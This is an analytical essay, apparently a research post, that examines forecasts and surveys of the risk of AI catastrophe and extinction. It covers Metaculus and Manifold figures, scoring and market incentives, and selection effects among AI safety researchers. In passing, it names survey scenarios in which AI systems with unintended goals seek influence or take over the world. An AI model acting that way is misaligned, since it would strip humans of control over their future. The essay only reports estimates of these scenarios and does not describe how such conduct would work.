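| August to October 2025 | 33% × 27% = 8.9% | 8.9% × 22% = 2.0% |

In the year after the first reasoning models, the implied risk of AI near-extinction fell by about 70%, while the implied risk of AI catastrophe fell by only about 15%. Most of the difference came from the question of whether an AI catastrophe would kill at least 95% of people. In September 2024, that question was at 65%, and Tamay's question on AI as the cause of a catastrophe was at 35%. By August 2025, the near-extinction question had dropped to 22%. Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series* (2019) shows it at 30%, with 309 forecasters, in a reading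 from 2025 or 2026, so the fall may have partly reversed.

Around the start of 2025, the middle half of answers to the near-extinction question ranged from 13% to 86%. When answers are that spread out, a few dozen new forecasts can move the median a long way, even if nobody revises an old one.

By June 2026, Metaculus forecasters put the chance that AI would be the cause of a catastrophe, if one occurred, at 25%. If the chance of any catastrophe was still about 33%, the implied risk of AI catastrophe was about 8%. This falls between the expert panel's medians from that spring, which were 2% if AI progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid, so the two sources are at least compatible.

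The product is only a rough guide to what forecasters believe. Each factor is the median of a different group, and few people may hold all three median views. Forecasters also disagree a lot about each factor. Tamay's *By 2100, will the human population decrease by at least 10%* (2018) showed that the middle half of forecasts for any catastrophe ran from 10% to 60% in August 2025. For AI as the cause, the middle half ran from 13% to 54% on one reading by Metaculus. Multiplying the low ends gives a 1.3% chance of AI catastrophe, and multiplying the high ends gives 32%.

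Tamay calculated the total risk of near-extinction by adding up the equivalent products for every cause. Around the turn of 2021–22, the weighted forecasts gave a total of 3.67%, and AI accounted for 70% of it. Adding the products assumes that only one of these disasters can happen, but treating the disasters as independent gave almost the same total, 3.64%.

### Real contradictions and differences of definition

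*Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk* lists Metaculus forecasts that seem inconsistent. The forecast probability of human extinction by 2100 was 0.3%, while community predictions on the Ragnarök questions implied a 12.16% chance of near-extinction and weighted forecasts implied 3.66%.

Part of that gap comes from definitions, since a disaster that leaves 400 million people alive counts as near-extinction but not as extinction. Metaculus forecasters have also estimated the chance that humans would die out within 20 years of the population falling below 400 million. Their community prediction was 30%, from 36 forecasters, and had fallen to 22%, from 44 forecasters, by October 2025.

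Using 30% as the link gives 4.5% × 30%, or about 1.3%, for the turn of 2024–25. This was roughly consistent with the 1% forecast on the direct question in January 2025. But 12.16% × 30% is 3.6%, twelve times the 0.3% in the earlier comparison. To reconcile 12.16% with 0.3%, forecasters would have had to think that survivors of near-extinction had about a 97.5% chance of avoiding extinction. The linking question implies only 70% to 78%, so most of that gap was an inconsistency.

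The 12.16% and 3.66% figures both use the near-extinction definition. They differ because they are different summaries, possibly from different dates, so calling either one "the Metaculus forecast" would be misleading.

Answers to a separate question about how existential risk depends on when AGI arrives ranged from 9.3% to 50%. Even 9.3% is hard to reconcile with a 0.3% chance of extinction. If existential risk in that question also means the death of at least 95% of people, a 30% chance that the survivors die out would imply a 2.8% chance of extinction. That is about nine times the 0.3% figure, but fairly close to the 2% of March 2024.

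The October 2025 forecasts conflict in a different way. The Ragnarök questions implied a 2.0% risk of AI near-extinction. Multiplying that by the 22% chance of extinction after a collapse on that scale gives an extinction risk of about 0.4%, but the direct question on AI cutting the population below 5,000 was at 2%. The two would agree only if nearly every AI disaster that killed 95% of people went on to kill almost everyone else. AI accounts for most of the near-extinction risk in the series, so the 22% should already reflect any belief that a hostile AI, unlike a nuclear war, would still threaten survivors after the collapse. The mismatch is therefore probably real, likely because different people answered each question.

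The forecasts put the chance of AI cutting the population below 5,000 at 2% and the chance of extinction from any cause at 1%. A few thousand people might survive, and rounding could account for most of the difference. The 2% forecast for extinction within five years of AGI is harder to reconcile with the 1%, because anyone confident that AGI will arrive well before 2095 should consider extinction by 2100 at least as likely.

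Using means instead of medians reverses some of these conflicts. In autumn 2024, Metaculus showed a mean of 36.1% for any catastrophe and 40.2% for AI being the cause if one occurred. Multiplying these gives 14.5% for an AI catastrophe. That is lower than the 19.1% mean for AI cutting the population below 5,000, although such a collapse would almost always count as a catastrophe too. The product may be too low because it ignores that people who give high answers to one question probably give high answers to the other. The 44 people who answered the newer question may also have been more worried than the hundreds who answered the others.

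At one point the community predictions for the seven possible causes of a catastrophe added up to 132%. The total can exceed 100% because, as a commenter on Tamay's post points out, the century could include more than one catastrophe, such as a nuclear war in 2030 and an engineered pandemic in 2060. If the seven dangers are independent and each has its stated share of a 33% total, the chance of at least one is about 37%. That is close to the original 33%, so the predictions are mostly consistent.

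### Manifold's price for AI wiping out humanity

Manifold's probabilities come from users trading shares with a play currency called mana, which Manifold says they can't exchange for cash. At a price of 14%, a "yes" share costs 0.14 mana and pays 1 mana if the event happens. A trader who thinks the true chance is 20% expects to make 0.06 mana on each share, so she buys, which pushes the price up. Someone who thinks it is 5% buys "no" shares, which pushes it down. The price settles when nobody wants to spend more mana moving it.

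Someone who stakes 10,000 mana moves a Manifold price more than someone who stakes 10, whatever their track records, so the price is not the median of what traders believe. In extinction markets, nobody would be alive to collect on a "yes" share, and a commenter on Kendiukhov's *AI Doom Markets* describes the prices as "mana-weighted polls".

In June 2026 the market on whether AI will wipe out humanity before 2100 stood at 14%, with 814 traders, according to Accrue's *Markets by James Dillard*. Manifold's price for the same outcome was 12–13% around the start of 2025. The difference is too small to call a trend, and no earlier price is available to show how the forecast changed after ChatGPT's release.

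The 14% is seven times Metaculus's latest probability of AI cutting the population below 5,000. The questions' different definitions can't explain the gap, because wiping out humanity is the narrower event and should be less likely.

Manifold's markets are also not very consistent with one another. Around the start of 2025, the markets for AI wiping out humanity by 2060, 2080, 2100 and 2150 were all at 12–13%, which implies almost no added risk between 2060 and 2150. Two markets on the same outcome by 2030 were at 5% and 13%. The one at 13% was due to return everyone's mana before 2030, so its traders were betting on how the price would move in the meantime. In a set of markets with fewer than 15 traders each, an AI disaster that killed at least 10,000 people was priced at 56% and one that killed at least 1,000 at 55%, although the second can't be less likely than the first.

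## New participants and weak incentives on forecasting platforms

The Metaculus question on human extinction by 2100 had 1,285 forecasters in January 2025 and about 1,800 that October. The community prediction was 1% both times. Because so many people joined in between, earlier forecasters may have changed their views even though the prediction stayed the same. On questions where the prediction did change, new forecasters could have caused the change.

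### How newcomers can change a prediction

According to its FAQ, Metaculus calculates the community prediction from each user's latest forecast. It numbers these forecasts from oldest to newest and gives forecast number *n* a weight of e^√n. The community prediction is the weighted median, the point with half of the total weight on either side.

In this invented example, six people have answered a question by January and three more join by October:

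| Order of forecast | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 (new) | 8 (new) | 9 (new) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | 1% | 0.5% | 2% | 1% | 1% | 8% | 5% | 5% | 10% |
| Weight | 2.7 | 4.1 | 5.7 | 7.4 | 9.4 | 11.6 | 14.1 | 16.9 | 20.1 |

In January the total weight is 40.8. Forecasts of 1% or less have 23.6 of that, so the community prediction is 1%. In October the total is 91.9, more than half of it from the newcomers, and the prediction rises to 5%. An ordinary median of the nine forecasts would be 2%. If the six earlier users then "reaffirmed" their forecasts by submitting the same numbers again, theirs would become the newest and the prediction would return to 1%, having risen and fallen without anyone changing their mind.

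Recent forecasts count even more on a question with many forecasts. With 1,800 forecasts, the newest 57 or so carry half the weight. If none of the January 2025 forecasters had updated, the 500 or so newcomers would have had about 99.9% of the weight by October. Some earlier users presumably did update, so the newcomers' share was smaller, but the January and October figures could still reflect the forecasts of largely different people.

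Metaculus also withdraws a forecast by default after 10% of the question's lifetime unless the user renews it. That is about eight years for the extinction question, which runs for 82 years, but only about 14 months for will_aldred's question about extinction within five years of AGI. The latter opened in July 2024, so its earliest forecasts could have started to lapse in September 2025, shortly before the reading that showed a rise from 1% to 2%. Metaculus' *News* lists "important updates" to automatic withdrawal in June 2025, but it is unclear whether the rule covered forecasts already made.

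To separate the effect of new participants from that of people changing their minds, an analyst would need individual forecasts from people who were active at both dates. The analyst could then compare that group's median in January with its median in October. Ideally, the group would include only people who updated or reaffirmed their forecasts between those dates, since a forecast untouched since 2019 may not be what its author believes now.

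Metaculus (2023) launched a public data tool, but the aggregate forecasts it provides aren't enough to answer the question. niplav (2022), who built a library of forecasting datasets, notes that researchers can ask Metaculus for private data. Nobody seems to have published an analysis of this private data for a question on AI catastrophe. The old weighted forecast gave less influence to users without a good record, so it could have served as a partial check, but Metaculus retired it in November 2024.

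### Why a correct forecast of extinction earns nothing

Metaculus scores forecasts when a question resolves, which for the extinction question means 2100 at the latest. Its scores are logarithmic. Someone who believes the probability is *q* and reports *p* can expect a score that depends on

q log p + (1 − q) log(1 − p).

The expected score is highest when *p* equals *q*, so forecasters normally do best by reporting what they believe. But the first term counts only if humanity dies out, when no forecaster would be alive to benefit from the points. A forecaster who ignores that term maximises (1 − q) log(1 − p), which is highest at *p* = 0. Anyone who cares only about points therefore does best by answering as close to zero as the site allows, whatever they believe. Metaculus users have pointed this out in comments, partly as a joke, though at least one active forecaster suspected that several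 people were serious.

In a prediction market, the buyer of a "yes" share faces the same problem. *Prediction markets have an anthropic bias to deal with* works out what a share is worth when extinction would cancel the bet. If *E* is the event and *X* is extinction before the bet is settled, the break-even price of a "yes" share is

P(E) × (1 − P(X if E)) / (1 − P(X)).

A "yes" share in a market on human extinction is worth nothing, because no one would be left to collect. The post suggests that this is a large part of why the real-money markets Polymarket and Kalshi don't offer bets on extinction. A trader on Manifold noticed an exception in a market that counts only biological humans, where "yes" bettors could win and still collect if everyone had been uploaded to computers.

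The price of worthless "yes" shares should fall towards zero, but traders have little reason to push it there. At Manifold's price of 14%, a "no" share costs 86 cents, if mana is treated as money, and pays one dollar in about 74 years provided humanity survives. That is an annual return of about 0.2%. A bond paying 4% a year would turn the same 86 cents into about $15.70. Even a trader certain that humanity would survive would do better with the bond unless the share cost less than 5.5 cents. Traders can't buy bonds with mana, but they can use it in markets that settle within weeks.

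Having to wait for a payout also discourages bets against an unlikely event more than bets on it. *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (Maresca, 2026) describes a model by the economist Werner Antweiler in which this pulls prices towards 50%. Suppose an event has a 20% chance, so a share that pays $1 if it happens is worth 20 cents. If the share sells for 18 cents, a buyer can expect to gain 11%. If it sells for 22 cents, someone betting against the event pays 78 cents for a share worth 80, an expected gain of less than 3%. Over a long wait, the first trade may still be worthwhile when the second isn't, so unlikely events tend to stay overpriced.

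People have so little to gain on either side of extinction markets that they trade mainly to express an opinion, which is why a commenter on Kendiukhov's post described the prices as "mana-weighted polls". The prices lack one strength of a poll, though, because nobody selects a sample of traders.

### How much the weak incentives matter

Most Metaculus users seem to answer in good faith. In January 2025, the middle half of forecasts on jzima's extinction question ran from 0.1% to 8%. If everyone had only been trying to maximise their score, nearly all forecasts would have been at the bottom of the scale. People who answered 8% or more were giving up points if humanity survives, and nobody can collect points if it doesn't. The forecasts around 0.1% are harder to interpret, because a sincere sceptic and someone trying to maximise their score would give the same answer.

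The reward for gaming the score is also tiny. One user guessed that Metaculus had a 6% chance of existing in 2100, that a current user had a 1% chance of being alive then, and that a surviving user had a 15% chance of caring about the score. By these guesses, the chance of all three is roughly 1 in 11,000, so even a slight wish to be accurate should outweigh that reward.

The same arithmetic makes the reward for accuracy just as small, though. Such small rewards are a good reason to doubt that many people cheat, but they leave no reason to expect the care that scoring encourages on questions that resolve sooner. Researchers who answer surveys aren't paid for being right either, so the platforms' incentives are probably no worse than the surveys', but the platforms lose their usual advantage of rewarding accuracy.

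Some platform forecasts fall outside the range of expert surveys, although defenders of the platforms say they fall within it. In the 2022 tournament, according to the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert gave extinction from any cause by 2100 a 6% chance and the median superforecaster 1%. The Metaculus figure is also 1%. For a catastrophe from any cause, however, the experts gave 20% and the superforecasters 9%, while the Metaculus forecast was 33% in October 2025. Manifold's forecast that AI will wipe out humanity is 14%, far above the 3% given by the tournament's AI experts. Agreement would be weak evidence of accuracy anyway, since forecasters can read the surveys before they answer.

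Weak incentives may make estimates easier to sway. One of the most active Metaculus users said that one of their comments "arguably changed the community's estimates by ~10%". This is the user's own estimate, and they didn't specify whether they meant a relative change or percentage points. It is plausible because a few recent forecasts can move the median. A persuasive comment may contain a good argument, but a change that starts with one comment doesn't show that hundreds of people independently became more or less worried.

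### Accuracy at longer horizons

Studies of resolved questions mostly find that forecasts are less accurate at longer horizons. Maresca cites a 2013 study by Page and Clemen of more than 500,000 transactions in 1,787 markets on Intrade, a former betting site. Prices were reasonably accurate close to the deadline, but for events further away they were too low for likely outcomes and too high for unlikely ones. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) finds the same pattern at long horizons on Kalshi and Polymarket in every subject it covers. If the pattern extends to Manifold's extinction market, that market's 14% probability is too high.

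Maresca's own experiment suggests that a long wait alone biases prices less than Page and Clemen's data imply. He had language models trade in simulated markets that settled after either four days or two years, with the same information in both. The longer wait biased prices by 0.72 percentage points, compared with 4.7 to 10.9 in Page and Clemen's data. Real distant events are also harder to predict, which may account for much of the difference. However, simulated traders may be more rational than people, and two years is a short wait compared with 74.

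Metaculus users don't have to tie up any money, so they avoid this bias, but their forecasts are still less accurate further from resolution, at least at first. Accuracy is usually measured by the Brier score, the average squared error, on which 0 is perfect and always answering 50% scores 0.25. In one analysis, community predictions scored 0.092 when questions resolved and 0.145 a year earlier. Three years earlier the score was 0.133, but only 57 questions had been open that long, and only eight had been open for five years. *Exploring Metaculus community predictions* reports that the retired weighted forecast scored 0.122 across all questions and times, slightly better than the community prediction's 0.127, though the gap can be larger for questions about AI.

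None of this evidence covers a time horizon close to that of a question about 2100. Most of it also concerns events far more common than extinction, and when an event doesn't happen, a forecaster who said 0.1% gets nearly the same Brier score as one who said 2%.

### Possible remedies

Kalshi and Polymarket now pay interest on open positions. In Maresca's simulation, interest removed about 83% of the loss of accuracy caused by the longer wait and raised the share of their wealth that traders put into the market from 17% to 62%. Interest reduces the cost of holding a long-term position, but no one would be alive to collect on a "yes" share if humanity went extinct.

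#### Questions about nearer events

Platforms can instead ask about warning signs that will be visible within a few years, as the 2023 collaboration between sceptics and worried experts did. For example, a forecaster might give a 20% chance that evaluators will find a dangerous ability in AI systems by 2030, and put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 10% if they do and 1% if they don't. Her overall estimate is then 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 1%, or 2.8%. The platform can score the 20% in 2030, which gives her a good incentive to forecast it accurately. The 10% and the 1% will still be unverified, and most of the disagreement about AI catastrophe may be over numbers like these.

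Extinction risk can also distort the prices of bets on nearer events, because extinction would cancel those bets, but the effect is small over short periods. In one example from *Prediction markets have an anthropic bias to deal with*, the risk of extinction within the year is 3%, and a Chinese invasion of Taiwan would cut it to 0.2% by disrupting the supply of AI chips. A share that pays out if China invades, and would otherwise be worth 9 cents, should cost 9.27 cents.

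#### Forecasts of future forecasts

Another proposal is to ask what probability people will give in five years. The forecaster in the example thinks there is a 20% chance she will say 10% and an 80% chance she will say 1%, so her average future estimate is 2.8%, the same as her estimate today. A consistent person's current estimate equals the average of the estimates she expects to hold later, apart from a small correction for the chance that extinction comes first. A platform could ask in 2026 what the forecast will be in 2031, ask in 2031 what it will be in 2036, and so on, and settle each question within five years.

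One such question already exists on Manifold. *The probability of "extremely bad outcomes e.g., human extinction" from AGI* (2024) is a bet on whether the median in the next Expert Survey on Progress in AI will be above 5%. In March 2026 the price was 64%, with 29 traders. The creator chose the 2024 survey to settle the bet and extended the deadline because its results hadn't appeared, so by then traders were guessing the result of a survey that had already taken place.

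The bet also shows that a forecast of group opinion can come true without anyone changing their mind. The median could rise above 5% because worried researchers became more likely to reply, and a forecast of the Metaculus prediction could come true because newcomers arrived. Even if neither happens, these forecasts test only whether people anticipated later opinion, not whether that opinion is closer to the truth.

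Some proposals would have people at the end of the century judge today's forecasts. The creator of one Manifold market plans to poll experts, and perhaps superintelligences, in 2100 about what probability people in 2023 should have given to AI causing extinction, or something worse, before 2075. If humanity survives, either a low or a high estimate could be judged right. But traders still have to wait until 2100, only 17 had taken part at one point, and those polled might not be able to tell whether the risk had been low or humanity had been lucky.

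#### Scores based on other forecasters' answers

Payment can also depend on other people's answers, as it did for the long-range questions in the 2022 tournament. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) reviews an experiment in which this method worked almost as well as paying for accuracy. People paid to predict others' answers spent as much time and consulted as many sources as those paid for accuracy. According to the review, however, the experiment was closer to scoring people against a good proxy for the truth than to having two groups predict each other. The results therefore support the method mainly where a trustworthy reference group exists.

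*Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) proposes a market that can pay forecasters without knowing the outcome. Forecasters report one after another, and the market has a fixed probability of ending after each report. When it ends, it pays all but a few of them according to how close their forecasts were to the final one. If the final forecast is *r*, someone who reported *p* gets a score of r log p + (1 − r) log(1 − p), which is highest when *p* equals *r*. The last forecaster has seen the earlier reports and has their own information, so their forecast should be a reasonable substitute for the outcome.

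For AI catastrophe, the last forecaster probably wouldn't know much more than the first. If everyone expects the final answer to be 1%, even someone who believes 20% would be well rewarded for reporting 1%. The choice of reference group could also change the result greatly. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* reports that, in the tournament, the fifth of superforecasters who best predicted other people's answers put the chance of extinction from any cause by 2100 at 0.4%, while the worst fifth put it at 7%. Among experts, the figures were 1.1% and 32%. Rewarding this skill would favour the lower estimates, and no result before 2100 could confirm that they were more accurate.

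## Estimates within the AI safety and effective altruism communities

People who work on AI risk usually give much higher probabilities of catastrophe than other groups. In February 2026, attendees of an invitation-only summit on existential risk gave a median of 25% for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Machine learning researchers' median for AI causing extinction or disempowerment was 5% in 2023.

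The main surveys of this community each had their own question and their own list of people to ask, so it is much harder to show that the community's worry has grown than that it exists.

### A baseline from 2008

An early estimate comes from a conference on global catastrophic risks in Oxford in July 2008. *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) reports that the median participant gave a 5% chance that superintelligent AI would cause human extinction before 2100. The median was also 5% for weapons made with molecular nanotechnology, 4% for war and 2% for an engineered pandemic. The median for extinction from all causes was 19%.

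Participants also gave a median of 5% for AI killing at least a billion people, the same as for extinction. They apparently thought an AI able to kill a billion people would probably kill everyone. For nuclear war, by contrast, the medians were 10% for a billion deaths and 1% for extinction. A billion people were about 15% of the world's population in 2008, so the question is fairly close to the later definition of AI catastrophe, apart from the five-year limit.

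Sandberg and Bostrom call the survey informal and advise treating its results with caution. They left out blank answers, some of which may have meant zero, so the medians may be too high. The participants had come to discuss every kind of catastrophe, so they are only loosely comparable to later groups of AI safety researchers.

### Two surveys in 2020 and 2021

*Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (Clarke, Carlier and Schuett, 2021) reports responses from 75 of the 135 AI safety and governance researchers contacted in August 2020. Respondents were asked to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to estimate how likely each of five scenarios was to be the cause. In three of the scenarios, AI systems pursue goals that people don't share: one system quickly takes over the world, many systems seek influence and then fail catastrophically, or systems pursue easily measured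 targets until humans lose some of their influence over the future. The other two were a war made worse by AI and deliberate misuse of AI.

The medians for the five scenarios were all between 10% and 12.5%, and the median for "other scenarios" was 20%. Respondents disagreed a lot despite these similar medians, and each scenario got 70% or more from at least one person. Their confidence in their answers was also low, with a median of 2 on a scale from 0 (answers chosen at random) to 6 (as certain as the odds of a fair die).

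Respondents also estimated how likely a catastrophe was, which the scenario figures don't show. One of the survey's organisers later gave the results in an online discussion. The median probability of an existential catastrophe due to AI at any time was 10% and the mean was 23%. For the next 50 years, the median was 5% and the mean was 12%.

In May 2021, a researcher at MIRI sent a two-question survey to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk and got 44 responses. The recipients came from MIRI's research team, OpenAI (including some who had recently left), DeepMind, Open Philanthropy, and research centres at Oxford and Berkeley. Both questions were about the chance that the future would be drastically less valuable than it could have been.

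| Cause of the loss, May 2021 | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Too little technical safety research | 20% | 30% |
| AI systems not doing what the people deploying them intended | 30% | 40% |

Some respondents gave a higher answer to the second question because developers might ignore good safety research or apply it badly. Individual answers varied widely. One person gave about 2% for both questions. On the second question, the mean was 80% among the five respondents who said they worked at MIRI and 21% among OpenAI staff.

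#### Why the later figures were higher

The 2021 medians were two and three times the 2020 median for a catastrophe at any time, although the surveys were only nine months apart and went to several of the same organisations. If anything, the second question should have produced lower answers, because it excluded deliberate misuse, which the 2020 definition included.

Part of the difference came from who replied. MIRI staff made up about 19% of respondents who named an employer in 2021, compared with 2% in 2020. Excluding the five MIRI staff would lower the 2021 mean on the second question from 40% to about 35%. Some of the 17 respondents who named no employer may also have worked at MIRI.

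The answer format probably affected the results too. In 2020, respondents chose from a list with fourteen options below 10% and only two above 90%, which may have made low answers seem normal. In 2021, respondents typed in their own number. The 2021 survey's author had also argued publicly that the risk was high, and he acknowledged that this could have influenced respondents.

Readers also disagreed about what "drastically less" meant. The author would have counted the loss of a tenth of the future's potential value, while others thought most of it had to be lost. Anyone using the lower threshold could reasonably give a higher probability. Because the two surveys differed in so many ways, they are not evidence that researchers became more worried between August 2020 and May 2021.

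### Samotsvety's forecast

Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with strong records on short-range questions, published its estimates in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT's release. Eleven members gave a combined estimate of 25% for the chance that AI systems with unintended goals would take over by 2100, assuming that no other catastrophe came before AI was advanced enough to do so. Individual answers ranged from 3% to 91.5%. To combine them, the group dropped the highest and lowest and took the geometric mean of the remaining odds.

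Six of the eleven had been highly engaged in effective altruism before joining. The other five had a combined estimate of 14%, which implies about 40% for the six, though this calculation is very rough because the extreme answers were dropped. Even 14% was far above the 2.13% that superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave for AI catastrophe by 2100. The two figures don't measure quite the same thing, because the 14% is for an AI takeover, which would not necessarily kill a tenth of humanity, the tournament's threshold for a catastrophe.

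The gap was also large when both groups assumed that AGI, defined similarly, would arrive by 2070. On that assumption, Samotsvety gave a 38% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI, while the tournament's superforecasters gave a 1% chance of human extinction by 2100 and 3% by 2200. Existential catastrophe is broader than extinction, and Samotsvety set no end date, but these differences would explain the gap only if Samotsvety put much of its probability on catastrophes that fall short of extinction or happen after 2200.

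Most of the forecasters had at least skimmed Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI, and they had discussed it section by section over several weeks. The member who compiled the forecasts expected a lot of scepticism in those discussions, but almost everyone gave at least a 5% chance of such systems disempowering humanity by 2070. He gives little weight to Metaculus forecasts about AI because he thinks fewer than a fifth of the people making them have done as much work as reading that report. This is a fair reason to prefer his group's forecasts, but people who find an argument plausible are more likely to spend weeks discussing it.

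The estimate predates ChatGPT, so it could serve as a baseline. A later forecast from the group would be comparable only if the same people made it, since replacing two or three of the eleven members could easily change the result by several points.

### The 2026 summit survey

The Summit on Existential Security is an event for people who lead or fund work on existential risk. Before the 2026 summit, attendees estimated the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". Fifty-nine of them allowed the organisers to publish their answers.

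The median answer was 25% and the mean was 34%. The middle half of answers ran from 14% to 50%, and the full range was 5% to 95%. Nine people answered 70% or more, and their answers contributed at least 10.7 percentage points to the mean.

The question didn't specify AI as the cause. One respondent wrote that most of their estimate came from indirect effects of new technology, such as nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation. The median for AI alone would therefore probably be somewhat lower, though most comments were about AI.

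Respondents also understood disempowerment differently. One didn't count a future as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence, even if humans as they are today no longer existed. Another put the probability of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they thought might not be bad. *Quick polls on AGI doom*, a set of small polls on a forum for effective altruists, found that about 80% of 21 respondents did not consider disempowerment to be "doom". The median probability of a catastrophe with mass loss of life was 15%, but only 12 people answered.

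Critics of the summit survey objected to the description of the respondents as leaders and key thinkers in AI safety. One estimated that the kind of people invited account for only about 30% of thinking on the subject, and complained that the organisers had circulated influential members' memos before polling everyone. An organiser replied that many attendees had probably answered before reading the memos. Another critic said a representative survey should include groups such as MIRI, campaigners for a pause in AI development and academic machine learning researchers. Some of those groups would probably have raised the median and others lowered it.

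### Did the community become more worried?

The table lists the estimates by date. The Samotsvety figure is a geometric mean of odds, so it appears in neither of the last two columns.

| Date | Respondents | Outcome | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2008 | Conference participants | Extinction from superintelligent AI before 2100 | 5% | – |
| August 2020 | 75 safety and governance researchers | Existential catastrophe due to AI, at any time | 10% | 23% |
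| May 2021 | 44 people working on long-term AI risk | Drastic loss of value because AI doesn't do what its deployers intended | 30% | 40% |
| September 2022 | 11 Samotsvety forecasters | Misaligned AI takeover by 2100: 25% | – | – |
| February 2026 | 59 summit attendees | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, any cause | 25% | 34% |

The 2026 median is more than double the August 2020 median but slightly lower than the May 2021 one. The two earlier medians differ from each other by more than either differs from the 2026 median, so the table doesn't establish a trend in either direction. It does show that many people in the field gave very high estimates before ChatGPT was released.

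An earlier edition of the summit survey would be a better baseline. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Summit on Existential Security 2023* describes a summit of the same name, also invitation-only, which the centre organised for a similar group of professionals. The 2026 results don't include a comparison with it.

LessWrong, a forum whose members have discussed AI risk since its early days, repeats many questions in its user surveys, including one about a catastrophe from any cause, not just AI, that kills more than 90% of humanity before 2100. *2022 Survey Results* lists a median of 70% and a mean of 59% from 161 people, without stating whether these are probabilities of the catastrophe or of avoiding it. The wording has been confusing in other years too. One draft asked for the chance that humanity would "NOT make it to 2100 without any catastrophe", until a reader asked for a version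 without the double negative. Comparing results from different years requires checking the exact wording, because a reversed question could make a 30% risk look like a 70% one.

#### Newcomers

The field has grown, so its average estimate can stay flat even when members change their minds. Suppose 100 people give an average of 25%, and over five years they lower it to 20%. Another 100 people join because recent AI progress has alarmed them, and their average is 30%. The overall average is still 25%, even though the original members have become less worried. Newcomers could also lower the average, if many of them join for interesting work or a good salary.

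The LessWrong surveys give some idea of the turnover. In both 2022 and 2023, the median respondent had found the community five years earlier. If nobody had joined or left, the median would have risen to six years in 2023. Only a quarter of the 2022 respondents said they had taken an earlier survey. Forum readers probably come and go more often than professional researchers, but a survey of either group in 2026 would include many people who weren't part of it in 2020.

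#### Departures

People who come to think the risk is small have less reason to stay in the field, and their departure raises the average estimate among those who remain.

There is some evidence that people have left the effective altruism movement. A survey by Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, in December 2023 and January 2024 found growing disengagement, and the complaints included too much emphasis on AI and existential risk. But the survey followed the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had been one of the movement's main donors, and people also had other reasons to leave. The movement's own regular survey had about 40% fewer respondents in 2024 than in 2022, by one reader's count, though this could also mean that fewer members chose to answer. Neither survey shows what the people who left believed about AI.

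#### Changes of mind

The 2020 survey has the most direct evidence that researchers revised their views. According to Clarke and colleagues, 69% of respondents said they thought it less likely than they had in their first year in the field that a single AI system would quickly take over the world. They were relying on memory, and may have raised their estimates for other AI disasters instead. The survey would also have missed anyone whose estimate fell so far that they left the field. The changes it describes happened before ChatGPT was released.

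The best evidence since ChatGPT's release comes from the 2023 adversarial collaboration, which recruited its worried experts partly through the effective altruism community. Six of these eleven experts lowered their estimates, and none raised them. The group is too small to represent the whole community, but the result suggests that worried people can become less worried.

Claims that the community's estimates have risen since 2022 therefore rest mainly on impressions. Repeating the 2026 survey would help, but with 59 widely spread answers, chance alone could move the mean by almost nine points between two samples. Surveying the same people again would detect much smaller changes, particularly if the organisers also contacted those who had left the field. Larger samples are also possible. *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* (Berg, 2024) reports that the company AE Studio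 gathered data from about 375 effective altruists and alignment researchers that year.

### How selection affects the numbers

Most people who go into AI safety do so because they already think the danger is serious, so a survey of the field will produce high estimates whether or not the danger is real. If a thousand people study the arguments and only those who then put the risk of catastrophe above 20% take jobs in the field, the field's median will be above 20% whether 20 people or 200 were persuaded. A survey of the field can't distinguish between these cases, although persuading 200 would be much better evidence that the arguments are good.

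The same pattern appears in several of these groups. Samotsvety's combined estimate was almost twice that of the members who had not been highly engaged in effective altruism. *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* describes a survey from 2012 to 2014 in which people working on the philosophy of AI and similarly speculative subjects gave about a 20% chance of existential catastrophe, while technical AI researchers gave about 7%.

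Selection explains why the average estimate among worried people is high. This makes their average weaker evidence of danger, but it doesn't show that they are wrong or provide evidence that AI is safe. People outside the field are also a selected group, because those who studied the arguments and found them convincing may have moved into it. Those who remain outside may have good objections, or may never have looked into the subject.

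Pressure to conform could push estimates up or down. One respondent to the 2020 survey recalled being uneasy about answering 65% on questions where they expected respected colleagues to say 10%, even though they thought the survey was anonymous. They answered truthfully, but others may have lowered their figures to avoid seeming strange. In an organisation where most people expect disaster, respondents could feel just as uneasy about giving a low estimate.

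Estimates from people who had no interest in the subject before being asked to study the arguments would be more informative. The available results conflict. Samotsvety's five less engaged members gave a 14% chance of an AI takeover, but some of the group's forecasters had joined through social connections. The tournament's superforecasters had months to hear the case for worry, and their median for human extinction from AI by 2100 fell slightly, to 0.38%. They are the better test of whether the arguments persuade outsiders because they were a much larger group with fewer ties to effective altruism, although many spent only part of their time on AI.

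## Why expected dates for advanced AI moved more than catastrophe estimates

Since 2022, forecasters have moved their expected dates for advanced AI many years earlier. Sarma and colleagues find the same shift in expert surveys, on prediction markets and in models that extrapolate from computing power. Most group estimates of the chance of catastrophe did not rise alongside this shift. In the researcher survey, the expected date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023, while the median probability of an extremely bad outcome stayed at 5%.

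Metaculus is a partial exception, because its weighted forecast of AI catastrophe doubled between June 2022 and September 2023. Its community predictions for 2024 and 2025 then implied that the risk was falling slightly.

### How far the dates moved

The table shows the year by which each group thought the milestone had an even chance of being reached. The researcher and Metaculus figures come from Grace and colleagues, and the panel figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute.

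| Forecasters | Milestone | Year, by date of forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Machine learning researchers | HLMI | 2061 (in 2016), 2060 (in 2022), 2047 (in 2023) |
| Machine learning researchers | Full automation of labour | 2136 (in 2016), 2164 (in 2022), 2116 (in 2023) |
| Metaculus users | AGI | 2039 (in 2023), 2031 (in 2025) |
| Panel experts | AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | 2050 (in 2026) |
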